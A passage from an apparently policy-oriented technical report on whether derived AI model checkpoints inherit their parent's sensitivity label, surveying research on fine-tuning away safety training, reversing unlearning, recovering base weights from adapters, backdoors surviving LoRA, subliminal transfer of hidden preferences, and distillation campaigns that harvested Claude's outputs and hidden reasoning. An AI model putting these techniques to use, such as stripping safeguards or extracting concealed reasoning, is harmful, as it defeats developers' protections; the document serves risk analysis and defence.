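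This kind of attack has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The Future of Life Institute compared eight leading developers in November 2025. Seven had released weights for at least one model, and the institute listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of those releases.

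A model's willingness to answer is only indirect evidence that particular knowledge survived. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact text of copyrighted books, which is easier to check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o plot summaries and counted matches of five or more consecutive words between its output and the originals. As released, the model reproduced 7.4 per cent of a book on average, and never more than 26 consecutive words.

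They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by other authors. Average coverage was 48.5 per cent, and the longest reproduced passage was more than 460 words. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, so the average overstates how much text the models reproduced in long passages. But in the most extreme case, GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in passages of 50 words or more.

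After fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, GPT-4o reproduced text from *Coraline*, which those novels don't contain, so the text must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels was about as effective, while machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books makes text from the original training retrievable again. Llama 3.1 405B gave the clearest comparison, because Meta published versions from before and after instruction training. The earlier version reproduced a lot of text and the later one very little, but fine-tuning the later one on Murakami restored most of it.

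Refusal training therefore doesn't justify lowering the label on a file that outsiders could obtain. It can still help as long as customers only use F through the developer's servers, but even then the developer has to monitor their fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues modified GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' own fine-tuning services, without access to the weights.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a piece of knowledge itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, with the aim of removing biology knowledge that could have harmful uses. They tested the results with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25 per cent, and then attacked each model. These are the scores for the original model and five of the methods:

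| Version | Biology score | Biology score after the best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Most of these methods look excellent before the attacks, because the model's biology score is close to what guessing would produce and it still converses well. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning, each one round of adjustments to the weights, could undo leading methods. TAR resisted the attacks best, but the TAR model struggled to write fluently, so few people would want to use it.

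One might object that the attackers simply taught the model biology again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) addresses this by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. It defines

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model scores 70 per cent and the unlearned model scores 63, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. In this example, guessing on four-option questions would give a recovery rate of 36 per cent, so even perfect unlearning wouldn't bring the rate to zero. For knowledge from the original training, recovery rates were above 88 per cent, so most of the information had stayed in the weights.

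Some evidence suggests why fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), some neurons learn during unlearning to suppress knowledge that remains elsewhere in the network. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks that compute logical formulas. After researchers erased one part of a formula, fine-tuning on unrelated parts moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data can also restore forgotten content in language models. A customer who fine-tunes a model could therefore restore an erased ability by accident.

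Some methods recover unlearned knowledge without teaching the model anything new. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that required several connected facts often recovered more than direct questions did. Che and colleagues also cite work showing that quantization can break unlearning. A 4-bit copy of an unlearned model could therefore be more dangerous than the unlearned model, even though the join would give both the same label.

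Fine-tuning also damages abilities by accident, but this doesn't necessarily make a fine-tune of F safer, because the damage may be reversible. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining. It keeps the strongest parts of ΔW, which tend to carry the new task, and discards the rest. The repair requires the original W, so a thief who had only the fine-tune couldn't use it. A developer would still need to show that ordinary further training couldn't restore the lost abilities.

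### Knowledge the model never had

Filtering the original training data has produced much stronger results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents containing terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped about 8 per cent of the main-stage training documents. On other subjects, the resulting models did as well as one trained on unfiltered data. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the unlearning methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

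In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models' data.

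But a filter that takes many training steps to reverse can still be cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. They also trained protein models without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance in models of every size, for $80 or less in the largest, which had 3 billion weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left many viruses out of its training data. Less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip undid the exclusion for a viral species that wasn't in the fine-tuning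 data.

Filtering has other gaps. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. They also note that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Even so, they report that refusal training and unlearning have withstood at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests, so filtering is the stronger method.

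However, the success of filtering doesn't justify relabeling F from High to Low. Filtering builds a new Low model, which has no weights from F and gets its label from its own training data.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that gives checkpoints something closer to portion marking, which they otherwise lack. During training, it steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a designated set of weights that the developer can later delete. In tests with biology, this removed more of the target knowledge than data filtering did for the same loss on other subjects. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run could then produce a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. A developer has to plan this before training, so it is too late to use the method on F.

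### Recovering the original from several fine-tunes

Several fine-tunes of the same base model can together reveal more than any one of them. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) reconstructed a base model from several full checkpoints that had been made from it with adapters. Their attacker had no access to the base model or the separate adapters.

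Each checkpoint is W + Mᵢ, where W is the weights that all the checkpoints share and Mᵢ is the low-rank change from one adapter. The method averages the checkpoints to get a first guess at W. It then works out which part of each checkpoint's difference from the guess could have come from an adapter, subtracts that part from the checkpoint, and averages again. Repeating this brings the guess closer to W. The attacker doesn't need training data and doesn't have to run the model.

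The table gives the average squared error in the weights as a power of ten, so −16 means an error of about 0.0000000000000001.

| Base model | Checkpoints used | One fine-tune | Plain average of the fine-tunes | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
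| Mistral 7B, then trained on human preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered image generator made almost the same pictures as the original. The five fine-tunes used to recover it came from a public website, so the attack didn't depend on specially prepared files. The attack on Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

The method works only under fairly narrow conditions. It doesn't work on models whose makers changed all the weights freely, which Horwitz and colleagues thought was probably the hardest case. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model with adapter-based safety training. They also knew of no defence against the method.

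Later work has extracted other information from weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images an image generator was fine-tuned on. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These would help a developer that had lost track of a checkpoint's lineage or suspected that someone else's model was derived from its own.

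If F was trained to refuse, recovering the base's exact weights adds little danger, because an attacker can remove the refusals from a single checkpoint anyway. Recovery matters more if fine-tuning really has destroyed something, or if the exact weights are the secret. The government's compilation rule fits this case well, so before approving a fifth adapter-based release from the same base, a reviewer should consider what it would reveal together with the previous four.

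### When fine-tuning raises the label

If a developer fine-tunes F on a hospital's records, the new model may memorise some of them. Even if it never outputs a record, it may reveal that the record was in the training data, and so that a particular person was a patient. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tests attacks that try to infer this from adapter-based fine-tunes. Weight decay, a common technique that discourages large weights, made almost no difference to the attacks' success. The join handles this risk properly by adding the hospital's policy to the developer's.

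Labelling a derived model with the join of its inputs' labels works less well for new skills, because two Low inputs can produce a dangerous model. For example, somebody could publish one of Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models because it performed poorly on viruses, and somebody else could restore that ability with viral sequences from a public database. The restored model would still be labelled Low, because the original model and the dataset were both public. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

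A fine-tune can also inherit a parent's flaws, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that planted backdoors typically still worked nearly 100 per cent of the time after adapter-based fine-tuning. If the parent came from an untrusted source, the fine-tune should therefore keep its "untrusted" label, even if all the new data are clean.

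### Differential privacy

A hospital might agree to a wider release if the developer could limit what the model reveals about each patient. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. Training involves chance, so M could produce many different checkpoints from the same data. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible checkpoints

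Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, adding or removing the record doesn't change the probabilities, so the record doesn't interfere with the result. A larger ε allows bounded influence. The δ term, which should be tiny, allows for rare cases that exceed the bound.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ana's record was in the data, and δ is zero. After studying the checkpoint, the outsider can be at most 52.5 per cent sure if ε is 0.1, and 73 per cent sure if it is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97 per cent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Calling a checkpoint "differentially private" therefore tells readers little unless the developer also states ε.

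Engineers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. This tends to make the model less accurate, and more noise gives a smaller ε. The guarantee also covers anything they later compute from the checkpoint without using the records again, so a quantized copy or a merge would need no new privacy analysis.

The guarantee covers individual records, so it weakens when a secret appears in many of them. If ten records mention the same fact and ε is 1, the bound on their combined influence is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training again on the same records weakens the guarantee further, because the values of ε add together. The guarantee also does not cover general skills or anything F memorised before the fine-tuning. A model could learn a dangerous technique from thousands of laboratory notebooks without depending much on any one of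 them. The hospital could therefore reasonably remove its policy from the label after a private fine-tune with a small ε, but the developer's policy on F would have to stay.

### Merging

A merge by averaging can count some models more heavily than others:

W_merged = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ

where the weightings λ add up to 1. If all the models are fine-tunes of the same base W, this equals

W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ

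Averaging models that share a base keeps the base weights in full and scales down only the changes from fine-tuning. In the ten-artefact example, an equal merge of F and its fine-tune has weights W + ΔW/2, halfway between two models labelled High. There is no reason to expect the merge to lack F's abilities, so the join of its parents' labels, High, is the right label.

Task arithmetic allows more freedom. An engineer subtracts the base from each fine-tune to get a "task vector", τᵢ = Wᵢ − W, and builds a new model as

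W_new = W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

These weightings don't have to add up to 1, and a negative one is supposed to remove a skill. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in a legal fine-tune and 0.44 in a medical one:

| Operation | New weight |
|---|---|
| Average the two fine-tunes | 0.52 |
| Add both task vectors in full | 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.54 |
| Subtract the legal task vector | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |

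Subtracting a task vector from a checkpoint is a poor reason to lower the checkpoint's label, since anyone who obtains the vector can add it back. Past results on unlearning also suggest that an attacker might be able to recover what was removed without the vector.

It is harder to predict how much of each fine-tune survives a merge. Averaging is one way to merge models, so the "plain average" column in the recovery table is some evidence. In all four cases the average was closer to the base than a single fine-tune was, so some of the separate changes cancelled out. If those changes included refusal training, a merge could weaken the refusals without affecting the base's abilities. Casper and colleagues list merging among the operations that can impair a model's safety.

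Dilution could also hide memorised data. Suppose the base is public, and a fine-tune on the hospital's records makes up 5 per cent of a merge. The join requires the hospital's label, which may be stricter than necessary because the merged model may no longer be able to reproduce any record. But prompting it for the records wouldn't be enough to show that it can't. GPT-4o seemed to have memorised little of *Coraline* until Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on another author's novels.

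In other merges the join is too low. For example, subtracting a published adapter from a published fine-tune (task arithmetic with a weight of −1) produces F from two Low files. A merge might also combine one parent's specialist knowledge with another's tendency to answer rather than refuse, producing a model more dangerous than either. The join is a sensible minimum for a merge's label, but someone still has to test the merged model for abilities that neither parent showed.

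## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's sensitivity?

Quantized copies, fine-tunes and merges of F all contain F's weights in some form, but a distilled student may contain none of them. In the ten-artefact example, engineers had F write a dataset and then trained a copy of O, the small open model, on it. The student's weights started out as O's, which are public. If F made the student dangerous, it did so through its outputs, meaning the text it wrote or the probabilities it gave to each word. The student's label should therefore depend on how much ability can be transferred through outputs, and on whether a developer can choose which abilities are transferred.

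### What the student trains on

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The fullest form of distillation trains the student to match the whole list. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), the usual loss at that point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

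The sum runs over all possible tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over many texts, and the loss reaches zero only when the two lists agree. Suppose there are just three possible tokens, and the logarithms are natural ones:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| wolf | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
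| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 |

Computing this requires the teacher's full list, which may have 100,000 entries for a real model. Developers have the list for their own models, and anybody can get it from an open one. Customers of a public service usually receive only text, in which the teacher has picked one token at each point. The student trains to make that token more likely, using the loss −log p_S(token). Averaged over many picks at the same point, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher (0.802 here). Text therefore pushes the student in the same direction as the full list, but with more noise, because seeing "cat" once doesn't show the student how the teacher ranked "dog" and "wolf".

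Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, but most writers now use the word for that too.

Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For 17 × 24, the answer alone teaches a student model only that the result is 408. A trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them, also shows a method that can be used on other numbers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the traces would be very hard to train on.

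In another variant, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites one developer's report that the teacher's feedback took about a tenth of the computing time and gave better results. This variant normally needs the teacher's probabilities too, so it is most useful to developers who distil their own models or open ones.

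### How much ability gets through

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes distillation as efficient transfer "with minimal performance loss". Whether that is true depends on the student's size and the task. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with four students that began as open Qwen2.5 models. These are their scores in per cent on AIME, on MATH (a set of competition problems) and on GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at graduate level):

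| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's weights and 91 per cent of its AIME score. R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the gap in running costs is much smaller. The smallest student does respectably on MATH but badly on the other two tests. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on GPQA.

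These scores don't show how much of the students' ability came from R1, because the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems. To measure that, someone would have to train the same starting model twice, with and without the teacher's data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that outsiders can't do this for commercial Chinese models. They would need the developer's base model and private data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

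Small students are weakest at recalling facts. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled and says they often do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks, even though human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. A developer worried about rare facts in virology therefore has a better case for lowering a small student's label than a developer worried about programming skill.

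A White House memorandum of April 2026 went further, saying that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). A student can outperform its teacher at some tasks because its developer also trains it in other ways, so it may need a higher sensitivity label than its teacher.

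Distilling F on harmless subjects only may not be safe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilling a frontier model could help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance at nearly everything. It also says that its safeguards do not transfer to the student. Anthropic gives no figures or experimental design, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, removing dangerous topics from F's dataset isn't enough to make the student Low.

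### Distillation through public services

The largest known cases of distillation involve outsiders who had no access to the teacher's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company's September report named more companies and gave much larger volumes:

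| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

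According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the exchanges for training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

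Other American organisations make similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

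The accusers have commercial or political interests, and the accused dispute how the matter is described. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which said Alibaba had not responded to its request for comment. Tian has a fair point that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method, but this doesn't answer the specific claims about fake accounts and volumes.

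The size of the campaigns is more certain than how much they helped. CNAS uses Lambert's estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion. On those figures, the companies had far more data than they needed, and CNAS argues that they would be unlikely to have spent so much without some benefit.

Lambert is more sceptical. In his account, distillation mostly helps early in fine-tuning, when it gives a model its first examples of how to reason or how to approach a new subject. A lot of reinforcement learning follows, and it now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the makers of open training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

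The agencies' advisory says Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Lambert thinks the dates make it likely that Fable 5 had no impact. The agencies were not careful about dates elsewhere in the advisory. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original R1, so it could have influenced only later versions. These disagreements are about how much the students gained and from which teachers. There is little doubt that useful behaviour can pass from teacher to student through a text service.

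### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student can also pick up something that no reader could find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
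2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The teacher and student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally depended on this.

Nief and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. They trained adapters of different ranks, and varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model who it is. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that mentioned wolves:

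| Adapter rank | "You are Qwen" in training and test | "You are ChatGPT" in training and test | ChatGPT in training, Qwen in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 61.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 97.9 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 17.9 | 0.6 |

With a rank-8 adapter, the ChatGPT prompt produced a student that talked about wolves almost every time, but the preference vanished when Nief and colleagues changed one sentence at test time. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and concluded that it is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

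A reviewer who tried to clear the dataset by reading all 10,000 lists would find no mention of wolves. Testing the student might not help either if the reviewer used a different system prompt from the one in training.

A liking for wolves is a tendency, though, and the experiment doesn't show that a teacher can also pass on knowledge, such as virology, through lists of numbers. The risk is greatest when a developer distils F into a student that started from the same base as F, and the main concern would be a hidden tendency to misbehave. The student in the ten-artefact example is probably not at much risk, because O is an unrelated model.

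### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also produce a student that lacks one of its teacher's abilities. Fine-tuning usually restores what unlearning has suppressed, because the knowledge remains in the weights. A student initialized with random weights starts without that knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distilling an unlearned model into such a student makes the removal last.

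Their first experiment used an ideal teacher. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the English-only model, using the KL loss. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each student on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that started as a copy of the bilingual model recovered Korean quickly, while the one that started with random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. The results were similar with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

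The two students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so a tester who only asked them questions would have given them the same label. But they differed in lineage, which means that a student of a safe teacher still needs a High label if it started as a copy of F.

A developer whose model already has the unwanted ability doesn't have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues next tried ordinary unlearning. They applied three unlearning methods to the original models and distilled each result into a student with random weights. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. On arithmetic, the best method left a teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 1.3 per cent on those it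 was meant to lose. The RMU teacher scored 62 and 6.8 per cent, and its student was less resistant.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws noise of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The unlearned model then acts as teacher until the damaged copy has recovered at least 95 per cent of its performance on the wanted skills, or has been through all the training data once. A larger α makes relearning harder and the repair longer.

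At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. If that ratio held for GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, UNDO would cost roughly $47 to $62 million. It saves much more on sorting data, because the developer has to label only about 0.01 per cent of the original training data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

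Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, using a test of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning in every setting they tried, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data. No one has shown that the method works on a frontier model.

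This is the best evidence so far for giving a derived checkpoint a lower label than its parent. The join would still label the student High, because F's unlearned copy taught it. But a student with random starting weights and a well-unlearned teacher can come close to a model that never had the knowledge, though it can't be safer than one. Maiwald and colleagues' work on filtered models suggests that a determined person could still add the knowledge with few resources.

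Anthropic's finding limits the benefit further. A student of F might have no virology knowledge and still learn the subject quickly because distillation from F had improved its reasoning. Lee and colleagues' smallest models were far too weak to show such an effect.

### If F's outputs are High

One consistent rule is to label all of F's outputs High. This is workable for the companies that the draft SL5 standard mainly concerns, which are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from that research than from selling access to the model. They would put the model on a network with no outside connections, so its outputs would stay inside, along with any students trained on them.

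The rule works badly for a model with customers. People publish F's output on websites and in public code without marking it. A collection of ten million web pages that includes one page by F is High under the join, and so is every model trained on it. Later versions of P, the public text collection, would therefore become High, followed by O and everything made from it. The label would spread to companies that have never used F. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model.

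The label would also apply to datasets that contain none of F's words. CNAS lists two ways to use a strong model without adding any text of its own, which are removing poor documents from a training set and grading another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose F reads ten million human-written documents and decides which to keep. The resulting set is High, for the same reason as the retuned O, although F contributed at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Those bits might improve a student considerably, but they can't contain much information about virology.

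### If F's outputs are Low

Any developer that sells access to F treats F's answers as Low in practice, since customers may read and publish them. The service is then a trusted downgrader, because it uses High weights to compute answers that it releases to the public thousands of times a minute.

This can give the same student two labels: High if engineers train O on F's text inside the company, and Low if a customer buys identical text and trains O in the same way. The engineers could even avoid the High label for their own student by sending their prompts through the public service.

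Outsiders can do the same on a larger scale. As in the card-number attack, each request may be within the rules while the requests together extract far more than the designers intended. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt is ordinary on its own, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, they can use the responses as a training set.

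Neither remedy for the card-number attack would suit F. Its developer can't fix in advance what the service reveals, because customers pay to ask their own questions. Keeping a running total would mean setting a lifetime limit on the service's combined output to all customers. If 4 billion tokens is enough to distil a model like R1, a popular service would reach that limit almost immediately and have to close.

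One compromise, based on the government's compilation rule, is that single answers could be Low while a large set of them, collected for training, would be High. A developer can apply this to its own datasets, and the student in the ten-artefact example would then start High even though F's individual answers are on sale. The developer would need to decide how large a set is too large. The figure of 4 billion tokens is a poor guide because it is for broad reasoning, and a narrow skill may take much less. The compromise also wouldn't stop an outsider from assembling the set.

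### Rate limits and hidden reasoning

Limiting the rate of outbound data can protect the weights of a very large model, but it does little against distillation. At about four characters per token, 4 billion tokens is 16 gigabytes of text, which takes four and a half hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. Sending a trillion weights at 16 bits each would take 23 days at the same rate.

Developers can instead limit how many tokens each customer receives. If the limit were 1 million tokens a day, one account would need about 11 years to collect 4 billion. But Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, enough to collect that many in a day. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. A limit low enough to stop that would also affect honest customers who run automated agents.

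Some distillers don't need accounts of their own. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Each of those people might have stayed well within any limit. The model's developer would have to add up what all the buyers of such transcripts receive, and it can't see those sales. Anthropic does look for linked accounts and coordinated traffic, and it may ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

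Hiding the reasoning limits what each answer reveals. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. If Lambert is right about the value of the full traces, distillers should lose a lot when they get only summaries. But the full traces have been hard to keep hidden. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

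Moonshot and DeepSeek found a more systematic way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's service returned a reference to the reasoning so that a later request could continue from it. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. As with the faulty login program that accepts a stored password as a user's guess, an outsider makes the system use a secret the outsider can't read. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning.

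The three US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A developer that suspects the wrong customer would then sell that customer worse answers. Such defences may also look stronger in tests than they are. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared students that train on whatever they receive with students that adapt to the defence. On two sets of mathematics problems, the adaptive students recovered substantially more ability, and the paper concludes that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

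Refusing to answer questions on a dangerous subject has clearly worked at least once. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's researchers then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

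## Should the label follow ancestry, capability or content?

The evidence on quantization, fine-tuning, merging and distillation supports different labels for different files. A developer whose engineers save new checkpoints every day still needs a general rule, and there are four main candidates.

Under *always inherit*, a file gets the join of its inputs' labels and keeps it. A program can apply this rule from the lineage record alone. Nobody has to decide which of F's abilities are dangerous or how to test for them, so the rule also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

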